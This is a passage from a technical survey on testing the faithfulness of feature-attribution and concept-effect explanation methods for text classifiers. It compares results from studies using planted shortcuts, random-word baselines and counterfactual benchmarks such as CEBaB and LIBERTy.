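| Average of the gradient's numbers | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
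| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The gradient norm was the best method for BERT but among the worst for the LSTM. On the LSTM, gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts. Its precision fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when a second token also had to be present, a drop that a test with one easy shortcut would not have shown.

BERT's design probably explains why some methods failed on it. Before its first layer, BERT normalises each token's embedding by subtracting the average of its numbers and rescaling the result. Adding the same amount to every number therefore leaves the output unchanged, and multiplying them all by the same factor has little or no effect. The average gradient measures the effect of adding, and gradient times input measures the effect of multiplying, so both are mostly noise. This would also explain why integrated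 gradients from a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, since the straight path to zero only rescales the embedding. With mask tokens as the baseline, integrated gradients did better on most shortcuts but still much worse than the gradient norm.

An experimenter who plants a shortcut knows which tokens matter without deleting any, so this test does not favour deletion as a scoring method. However, the invented tokens decide the label completely, whereas a real classifier may combine many weak cues. Bastings and colleagues also trained only one model for each setting, so their figures don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

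### The first broad comparison

Most early comparisons used one type of network or one dataset. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) used three types of network and three datasets in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. The networks were BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words. The datasets were long film reviews, tweets and e-SNLI, which contains sentence pairs in which one sentence may or may not follow from the other. To measure faithfulness, they masked from 0% to 100% of the words in steps of 10%, in order of their scores, and computed the area under the curve of performance lost against the percentage of words masked.

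They also measured agreement with human highlights, how well the scores indicated the classifier's confidence, and whether similar activations led to similar scores, both across training runs and across texts. They rescaled all five measures to 0–1 and averaged them. A gradient method had the highest average in seven of the nine combinations of network and dataset, and LIME had the highest in the other two. Deleting one word at a time did worse overall. For BERT on film reviews, it averaged 0.323, compared with 0.517 for random scores.

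These averages mix faithfulness with other qualities, so they are a poor guide to which words a classifier used. But gradient methods also did best on the masking test alone, so leave-one-out deletion does not always score highest despite its built-in advantage. That test replaced many words at once with mask tokens, while the deletion method replaced single words with zeros.

### Beating random words

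Current language models are harder to test, because ordinary deletions often produce text that they find strange. *ICE*, the 2026 framework by Basu and Chakraborty, compares an explanation with random sets of the same number of words. Taking the top 20% of words as r, it computes the share of the prediction that they retain,

NSR = [s(r) − s(∅)] / [s(x) − s(∅)],

where s is the model's score for the predicted label and ∅ is an empty input. In one illustration the full text scores 0.78, the explanation's words alone score 0.72 and an empty input scores 0.50, so the NSR is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. The **win rate** is the share of 50 random sets that retain less. Here the explanation beats 46 of them, a win rate of 92%. If words from other reviews fill the gaps, the win rate of the same explanation falls to 44%.

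Deletion does the same damage to random sets, so comparing against them largely corrects for it. Methods that search for words by removing others still have an advantage, because a search for the highest NSR would almost always score best.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. They averaged attention over all layers and heads. Some of the win rates were:

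| Model and task | Attention, deletion | Attention, infill | Gradient, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.1, e-SNLI | 85.2% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% | 53.9% |
| GPT-2, e-SNLI | 64.0% | 68.2% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek, news topics | 49.4% | 46.7% | 39.1% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention looks faithful under deletion but worse than random under infilling. On long film reviews, infilling gave higher figures than deletion for most models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves badly broken text.

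Attention beat gradients under deletion in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. These include six of the seven models on news topics, although the paper recommends gradients for that task. This lead does not make attention reliable, because several of its win rates were close to 50%.

The paper also counts 18 of the 56 results under deletion as worse than random, 14 of them for gradients. Half of the 18 lie between 45% and 50% and could easily be due to chance. Other results in the paper have 95% confidence intervals of up to 5.5 points either way, and ties count as losses. The lower figures are more convincing. In four film review sentences that the paper examines, gradients on Llama 3.1 picked function words such as "a" or other uninformative words, and lost to every random set under both deletion and infilling.

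On BERT, the methods ranked differently on short and long texts. With short sentences, the words LIME chose preserved the most of the prediction (0.617) and those the gradient chose preserved the least (0.394). With long reviews, the gradient scored highest at 0.519 and LIME fell to 0.182. Even LIME's result on short sentences was statistically significant for only 11.4% of texts.

### Keeping the same amount of text

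A soft test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, instead of removing only the top words. Huang and Chan noticed that this favors methods that give every word a high score, because more of the text is kept. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, plain gradients kept 21, and value zeroing, which measures the effect of setting a token's internal representation to zero, kept 8. Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, on the soft version of sufficiency.

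Their correction raises each score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of words and π is the share to keep. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. They vary π from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the curve. Averages over three classification tasks and two text-generation tasks are below. Higher is better for both measures.

| Method | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
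|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

No method is consistently best on sufficiency, and the differences among the methods are small compared with their lead over random scores. Grad-ELLM has the highest comprehensiveness on both models, but on Llama this depends on one task, answering yes/no questions about a passage. Without that task, its average is 0.55, behind value zeroing and attention at 0.57. Huang and Chan also used the same two measures to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each model and dataset, but left most of the other methods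 at their default settings.

Random scores are hard to beat on comprehensiveness. On short film review sentences with Mistral, they reached 0.466 and beat every method. The methods outperformed random scores mainly when π was above 0.5, which may mean that the models need a lot of context or that the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

Huang and Chan also ran an ordinary deletion test that counted changed labels, and value zeroing had the best average on Llama. They note that value zeroing would in theory be the best possible method if the test measured changes in probability. It took 45 seconds per review, while attention and Grad-ELLM each took about 0.3 seconds.

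### Letting an editor rewrite the top words

To keep the test texts natural, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a counterfactual generator in their 2024 protocol. They trained language models as editors that fill gaps in a text to fit a given label. For each text, the editor first rewrites the top 10% of words and tries to produce the classifier's second most likely label. If the label doesn't change, the editor rewrites the top 20%, and so on up to 50%. A method does better if the editor needs to rewrite fewer words. With one of the three editors, the average percentages were:

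| Method | Fine-tuned, film reviews | Fine-tuned, news topics | Prompted, film reviews | Prompted, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Removing one word | 35.5 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 45.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 44.9 |

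For the fine-tuned Gemma-2b, the three editors gave much the same rankings of the methods as deletion, mask tokens, unknown-word tokens and blocked attention, so natural rewriting made little difference. For the prompted version, the three editors gave similar rankings to each other, but the rankings from the other four replacements correlated poorly, so rewriting did change the rankings. On news topics, no method consistently beat random scores for the prompted model.

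The editors' agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove their ranking right. Their task is to flip the label, and they can do that without changing the words that caused it, as in the earlier swap of "dull" for "unbearable". Methods score well under this protocol if they find positions where some change could flip the label. The gradient norm measures something close to this, which may partly explain its good results.

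### Why the rankings disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from using the same name for different formulas. For gradient times input, Atanasova and colleagues tried both averaging the products and taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which ignores their signs. For BERT on tweets, the square-root version averaged 0.754 across their five measures, among the best of their methods, while the averaged version scored 0.307, among the worst.

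Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed integrated gradients with only five steps, far fewer than the method's inventors usually needed. Bastings and colleagues report that another team identified single-token shortcuts with only 12% to 13% precision, and attribute the low precision to that team's use of averaged gradients.

The size of the explanation can also reverse a ranking. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests of GPT-2 on German text, gradients beat attention by 54.5% to 47.2% when the explanation contained 10% of the words, but lost by 42.0% to 66.6% when it contained half of them. Prompt wording also affected the results on English film reviews, where GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 72.7% with a standard prompt and 43.4% with a minimal one.

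These studies therefore do not support a general ranking of methods. The gradient norm is a reasonable first choice for a fine-tuned BERT, since it did well in tests with planted shortcuts and in the 2020 comparison. For prompted models, the results vary too much between tasks to recommend any method without testing it.

### Testing a method before using it

An analyst should run these tests on the classifier they want to explain, with the settings they plan to use:

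1. **Include random scores.** Compare each explanation with at least 50 random sets of the same number of words, and report the win rate. A method that cannot beat random words is not worth using, however sensible its highlights look.
2. **Remove words in at least two ways.** Deletion and infilling from other texts both work with prompted models. If the results agree, as they did for Qwen on e-SNLI, the conclusion is stronger. If they differ, report both figures and do not average them.
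3. **Plant a shortcut like the suspected one.** Someone who suspects that a classifier reads ratings such as "7/10" should plant tokens that decide the label only together and in order. This requires training a copy of the classifier, so it's impossible for a model available only through a provider's interface.
4. **Look for built-in preferences.** *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes a test on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as mixtures of nouns, determiners and full stops, with labels that nobody could predict from them. Without a position preference, a method should put its top score at each position in about 5% of texts. A preference shared by every method may come from the trained network, while one found in a single method probably comes from that method. In ordinary sentences, by contrast, a method that highlights an initial "a" could be favouring either articles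 or first words.
5. **Report the uncertainty.** Resample the test texts with replacement a few hundred times and give the range that contains 95% of the results. If the claim is about a type of classifier, repeat the test on several training runs. An analyst who compares many methods should also correct for the number of comparisons, because some will look better than random by chance.

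## Testing concept effects against known answers

The tests with planted shortcuts worked because the experimenter knew which tokens determined the label. An **interventional benchmark** provides a similar known answer for concepts. It contains pairs of texts that are meant to differ only in one concept and whatever else changes as a result. Running a classifier on both texts gives the effect of the change, and each explanation method has to predict that effect without access to the second text.

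### Scoring a prediction

Suppose a classifier has three classes and the true effect of a change is e = (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3). If a method predicts m, Abraham and colleagues measure its error in three ways:

L2 distance = ‖e − m‖

cosine distance = 1 − e·m / (‖e‖ ‖m‖)

norm difference = | ‖e‖ − ‖m‖ |.

The cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects, the norm difference compares only their sizes, and the L2 distance depends on both. Later papers report the average of the three.

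| Prediction | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| (+0.2, +0.1, −0.3), the exact opposite | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.92 |
| (0, 0, 0), no effect | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

Cosine distance is undefined when a prediction is zero, so the last row counts it as 1, halfway between agreement and opposition. A prediction of "no effect" therefore incurs a penalty of at least a third of a point in the average, however small the true effect is.

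Many methods produce importance scores that have no natural unit, and these measures treat them unfairly. Order-faithfulness avoids this, because it only requires a method to rank effects correctly. Toker and colleagues compute it for two changes, a and b, to the same text, as the share of classes for which

sign(e_a − e_b) = sign(m_a − m_b).

If the true effects are (−0.4, +0.1, +0.3) and (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2), their difference has the signs −, + and +. If a method predicts (−0.2, 0, +0.2) and (−0.1, −0.2, +0.3), the difference has the signs −, + and −. Two of the three signs match, so the method scores 2/3. Multiplying all its predictions by ten would not change the score.

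### What the order theorem guarantees

The theorem of Gat and colleagues only requires a method to rank average effects correctly. Methods based on approximate counterfactuals always do, because the theorem defines their errors as averaging zero, so their expected score equals the CaCE.

The restaurant example shows how a method that uses only the texts, the classifier's outputs and the labels of one concept can fail. The classifier computes 1 + 2 × food + 1 × service, so food has an effect of 2 and service an effect of 1. Now suppose that expensive restaurants, and only they, serve good food, and that their guests write in a formal style. A second classifier ignores the food and computes 1 + 2 × formal style + 1 × service. It gives every review in the collection the same score as the first classifier does, but its food effect is 0, so service now matters more. A method that sees only texts,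 scores and food labels has the same data in both cases and must rank the concepts the same way, so it is wrong about one of the classifiers. (The formula in the published proof has two signs the wrong way round and would enlarge the first effect. Swapping them repairs the argument.)

The theorem's categories depend more on assumptions than on the type of method, so one method can fit both. For example, matching each review to the most similar one with good food, using a general-purpose encoder, requires only texts, outputs and food labels. That places it among the methods that can fail under the theorem, but it would also count as a counterfactual method if its matches were right on average. Rewriting reviews can fail too. If a language model praised the food and also made the style more formal, the estimated effect for the second classifier would be 2. Whether a method counts as counterfactual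 depends on whether its errors average zero, which has to be tested on a benchmark.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

CEBaB, which Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, was the first large benchmark of this kind with natural text. Its 15,089 texts come from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. Crowd workers had to edit a review to meet a given goal, such as making the food sound bad or hiding the writer's opinion of it, without changing anything else.

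Five workers then labelled each text's view of the food, service, ambiance and noise as positive, negative or impossible to tell, and five rated the text overall from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited concept matched the intended one. For 88% of texts, at least three of the five raters agreed on the number of stars.

The edits are imperfect counterfactuals. For example, one reviewer complained that a place was at heart a hotel restaurant. A worker asked to make the review describe a noisy place replaced "HOTEL" with "extremely loud", which also removed the original complaint, and the rating fell from three stars to one. There are two edits for each of 176 combinations of review and goal. In most of these pairs, the ratings differ by at most one star, but they don't always match, so even a perfect explanation method would not reach an error of zero.

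The benchmark measures effects on a classifier, which may differ from effects on people. Changing the service from bad to good raised human ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised a fine-tuned BERT's predictions by 1.42. For food, the effects were close, at 1.84 for human ratings and 1.90 for BERT.

Abraham and colleagues compared seven methods. The simplest is Approx, which matches reviews on their predicted concept values. CONEXP subtracts the average output for one value of the concept from the average for the other. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four concept labels, then changes one label. TCAV, CausaLM and INLP appeared earlier, and ConceptSHAP divides the output among concept directions by Shapley values. The errors for BERT with five classes were:

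| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Random probabilities | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

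A baseline that needs no access to the classifier's internals thus did better overall than every published method, although S-Learner had the lowest L2 distance and INLP the lowest cosine distance. TCAV was no better than random. Abraham and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM. Across all four networks, Approx and S-Learner, the two simplest methods that take the other concepts into account, tied for first place with an average of 0.62 each.

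The other methods fail partly because they don't estimate the effects that the benchmark measures. CausaLM and INLP estimate the effect of removing a concept, so they make the same prediction whether the service changes to good or is no longer mentioned, while Approx and S-Learner take the specific change as input. TCAV originally counted how often a gradient is positive, and Abraham and colleagues had to adapt it to produce effects. These results are a good reason not to use such methods to predict a specific change, but they are weaker evidence about whether erasure methods correctly measure the effect of removing a concept.

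### Generated texts on the same reviews

In 2023, Gat and colleagues used CEBaB to test both rewriting by language models and a similarity measure they had trained. They explained five classifiers, three fine-tuned and two prompted versions of Llama 2, and averaged the three distances over 24 concept changes.

| Method | One text per estimate | Ten texts per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 |
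| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, instruction only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Their trained matching model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Encoder trained to predict stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random match with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated texts had just over half the error of the best matches. Among the matching methods, the number of texts mattered about as much as how they were chosen. Averaging ten randomly picked reviews, matched only on the changed concept, gave an error of 0.54. That is lower than the 0.58 for a single careful match from Approx and almost as low as the trained model's 0.52. Comparisons of matching methods should therefore use the same number of matches for each method.

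The trained model's weakness was the collection of candidates it chose from. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to that collection, the model's error fell to 0.09, so it could select the right text when the collection contained one.

The generators' lead is harder to interpret. The reference effects come from human edits, and T5 had learned from pairs of texts written by people doing the same editing task. A low error shows that a generator edits as people do. It would also show that the generator can predict what a diner would have written after a different meal, but only if the human editors could predict this themselves.

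Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark from tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change, in which the concepts are the writer's age, gender and job. GPT-4 wrote the reference texts. ChatGPT's rewrites had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the trained matching model and 0.66 for random matches. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that language models wrote both the rewrites and the reference texts used to judge them.

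### Documents with known equations

LIBERTy, released in January 2026, does not use human editors. Toker and colleagues wrote a structural causal model for each of three kinds of document, so they know exactly how a change in one concept affects the others. Classifiers predict violence at work from interviews between human resources staff and nurses; predict migraine, sinusitis or influenza from posts on a medical forum; and sort job applicants' personal statements into three grades of quality.

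In the model for applicants, gender affects the grade only through education. Changing an applicant from a woman to a man can therefore change a bachelor's degree to a master's. Work experience and certificates may change too, because they depend on education.

GPT-4o turns the concept values into text. It also receives a persona and a template, which stay the same within a pair. The persona supplies details such as a biotech analyst's reason for choosing the job and a family anecdote. The template sets the structure and is taken from real forum posts or personal statements. If GPT-4o sampled its words at random, it could write a completely different story each time, and the texts in a pair would differ in unrecorded ways. With random sampling switched off, it writes much the same bland text for every applicant. Personas and templates restore the variety, and because they are recorded, they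 can serve as the noise in the causal model.

The three test sets contain 1,317, 932 and 998 pairs. Toker and colleagues explained five classifiers. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on 1,500 documents per task, and prompted Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o without any training. The averages over all datasets and classifiers were:

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
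| Matching on predicted concept probabilities (ConVecs) | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Texts generated by Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (medical posts and fine-tuned classifiers only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

This ranking almost reverses the one on restaurant reviews. Generated texts, which ranked first there, now rank below every kind of matching. The encoder trained on the label ranks first, although it did no better than a random match on single restaurant reviews. It may have done well partly because it resembles the classifiers it explains. It is a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and its error was 0.16 when it explained DeBERTa but 0.48 when it explained GPT-4o, where ConVecs was not far behind at 0.52.

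### What guessing would score

LIBERTy doesn't report a random baseline, but we can calculate one from its published figures. A method that assigns effects at random agrees with the true sign half the time, so it scores 0.50 on order-faithfulness, compared with 0.49 for the generated texts.

A natural baseline for the error is to predict that no concept ever has an effect. Toker and colleagues report how much each classifier's probabilities moved for each concept, as a sum of absolute changes. This sum averages 0.51 over concepts, classifiers and datasets. With three classes, a sum of S corresponds to a length ‖e‖ between 0.61S and 0.71S, which here is 0.31 to 0.36. For a prediction of zero, the L2 distance and the norm difference both equal this length. If the cosine distance is counted as 1, the baseline's average error is between 0.54 and 0.57. The generated texts scored 0.55, which is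 within that range.

On average, then, Gemini's rewrites were no more informative about these classifiers than guessing at random or predicting zero for every effect, but the results varied widely. For the three fine-tuned classifiers, order-faithfulness was 0.67 on the nurse interviews, clearly better than chance, and 0.47 on the medical posts. For Llama on the medical posts it was 0.10, which is too low to be explained by random guessing. Predicting effects in the wrong direction would give such a score. So would ties, because if the classifier returns the same output for two rewritten texts, the predicted difference is zero and cannot match a positive or negative one. The averages don't show which cause is responsible, so someone should read the texts before treating the 0.10 as a property of the method.

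The same calculation shows that the better methods hardly improve on predicting no effect. Llama's outputs on the nurse interviews changed so little that predicting no effect would have an error of 0.42 to 0.44, while five kinds of matching had errors between 0.37 and 0.42.

### Do the errors average out?

These results allow a rough test of the theorem's premise that the errors in rewritten texts average zero. If the premise holds, the average error should shrink as more texts are added, and the ranking of concepts over a whole dataset should be nearly right even when the estimates for single texts are poor.

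Toker and colleagues computed such rankings by averaging each concept's effects and then comparing every pair of concepts. Averaged over the five classifiers, the rankings from generated texts put 77% of pairs in the right order on the nurse interviews and 48% on the medical posts. For a single classifier, a random ranking of the seven symptoms would get between about 18% and 82% of pairs right nineteen times out of twenty, and all five classifiers' results on the medical posts fell within that range. A shortage of texts is unlikely to be the main reason for the low score, since matching with the fine-tuned encoder got close to 90% of pairs right on the same test set. Gemini's errors on the medical posts were probably systematic, and the theorem does not protect against systematic errors.

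### Why the ranking reversed

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to language models editing text as people do, without accounting for what else a change of gender would alter in LIBERTy's artificial world. Matched examples come from that world, so they reflect its regularities.

But the matches and the reference texts come from the same language model as well as the same causal model. GPT-4o wrote the originals, the counterfactuals and all the candidates for matching, and the fine-tuned classifiers learned from its text. Gemini wrote only the rewrites. If a classifier reacts to a feature of Gemini's writing that has nothing to do with the applicant, that reaction counts as an error in the rewrites, and matching cannot produce the same error.

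The reference pairs also differ by more than their concepts. In one published example, only an applicant's socioeconomic status changes, from low to medium, but GPT-4o wrote a largely new statement in which she now mentions leading teams and increasing client engagement. This is a legitimate counterfactual under LIBERTy's definition, because GPT-4o is part of the process that produces the texts. But for a classifier that grades applicants, the measured "effect of socioeconomic status" then includes any effect that mentioning team leadership has on the grade, which a careful editor who changed only the background could not predict.

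The two accounts predict different patterns of error. In the nurses' model, the department affects only the risk of violence, so changing it should alter nothing else in the interview. If unknown consequences caused all the error, generated texts should have small errors for changes of department and large ones for changes of gender or race. If Gemini's style or GPT-4o's free rewording were the cause, the errors should be about equally large for both kinds of change. The published errors are averages over all concepts, so they can't show which account is right.

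The earlier comparison of prompts doesn't resolve it either. The prompt described as fixing all other concepts had a slightly lower error than the one that listed the mediators (0.54 against 0.57), but as printed it also includes a note that linked concepts may need adjusting. A cleaner control would be to have Gemini rewrite each document without changing any concept. Any change in the classifier's output would then be due to the rewriting alone.

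Both explanations are probably partly right. The reversal is good evidence that success against human edits does not carry over to total effects in a world unfamiliar to the editor. It is much weaker evidence that matching would beat generation on documents written by people, where the candidates would vary in style and the encoder would no longer be working on the kind of text it was fine-tuned on.

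### Race, gender and age

Researchers can also use LIBERTy to study the classifiers themselves. The table shows how much each concept changed the classifiers' outputs, measured as the average sum of absolute changes in probability, alongside the concept's effect on the true label in the causal model.

| | Nurses: race | Nurses: gender | Nurses: age | Applicants: race | Applicants: gender | Applicants: age |
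|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Llama, prompted | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| True effect | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

Toker and colleagues note that the prompted models react less to demographic concepts, and suggest that the models' developers trained them to. This may be so, but the results for other concepts cast doubt on it. For the nurses, Llama reacted about equally little to all seven concepts, with figures between 0.21 and 0.23, even for department, whose true effect is 1.23. For applicants, GPT-4o's reaction to race was 66% of the true effect, compared with half for education and 38% for certificates. The prompted models were given no labels from the artificial world, so there is no reason to expect their reactions to match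 the true effects.

The exception is the effect of a nurse's race on GPT-4o, which is larger than the true effect. These are total effects, and race influences the department in this causal model. The department had a strong effect on GPT-4o (1.20), so its predictions may have changed because of "emergency" or "psychiatry" rather than race itself. To test whether a model discriminates by race, an auditor would have to measure the direct effect by changing race while holding the department fixed.

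### Classifiers that state their own reasons

A prompted classifier can return a reason along with its label, and investigators can check that reason by measuring the effect of the concept it cites. Suppose a model grades an applicant as ordinary and returns "too little experience" as the reason. The investigator edits her statement to show more experience, leaving the rest unchanged, and runs the model again with the same instructions. These include the request for a reason, since asking for one can change the answer. If the grade stays the same, the stated reason is doubtful. If changing her gender instead changes the grade, the explanation also left out a factor that affected it.

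Comparing a model's stated reasons with measured effects is fair only if both refer to the same thing. An explanation that excludes gender may be right about the direct effect even though the total effect is large. A stated reason can also be genuine without being necessary. If a comment contains two insults, an explanation that cites one of them gives a sufficient cause, even though deleting that insult alone doesn't change the prediction.

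A model's stated reasons can also come from the wording of the prompt. The instructions that Toker and colleagues gave GPT-4o for the nurse interviews list gender, age, race and four other factors as linked to violence. If GPT-4o then cited a nurse's age, it might only be repeating its instructions. The measured effect of age on GPT-4o averaged 0.30, about a quarter of the effect of the department. An auditor would need an average like this to judge how much weight to give such a statement.

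In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) use activation patching to find which parts of the input and network drive a language model's answer. They do the same for its explanation and treat agreement between the two patterns as a sign of faithfulness. This avoids the damaged inputs they criticise in earlier tests. Across models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, those trained to follow instructions and human preferences tended to give more faithful explanations by this measure. Such agreement shows that an answer and its explanation draw on similar computations, but not that the explanation names the right cause. A model could process the word "experience" in the same places both times and still describe its influence wrongly.

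Measures of faithfulness therefore need tests with known answers too. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) presents one called Causal Diagnosticity. It edits a language model's knowledge so that one of two explanations fits the edited model's reasoning and the other does not, then counts how often a measure scores the right one higher. A random measure would do so half the time. Results varied across models and across the four tasks, which included fact-checking and counting objects. The best measure overall replaces the model's written reasoning with meaningless filler and checks whether the answer changes. Measures with graded scores generally did better than yes-or-no measures but were sensitive to noise.

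An edited model is a synthetic case, like LIBERTy's nurses. The experimenter knows the right answer because they put it there, but the edit may not have changed the model's reasoning as cleanly as intended. Before relying on a measure that uses an edited model, an investigator can check that the model answers related questions consistently with the edit.
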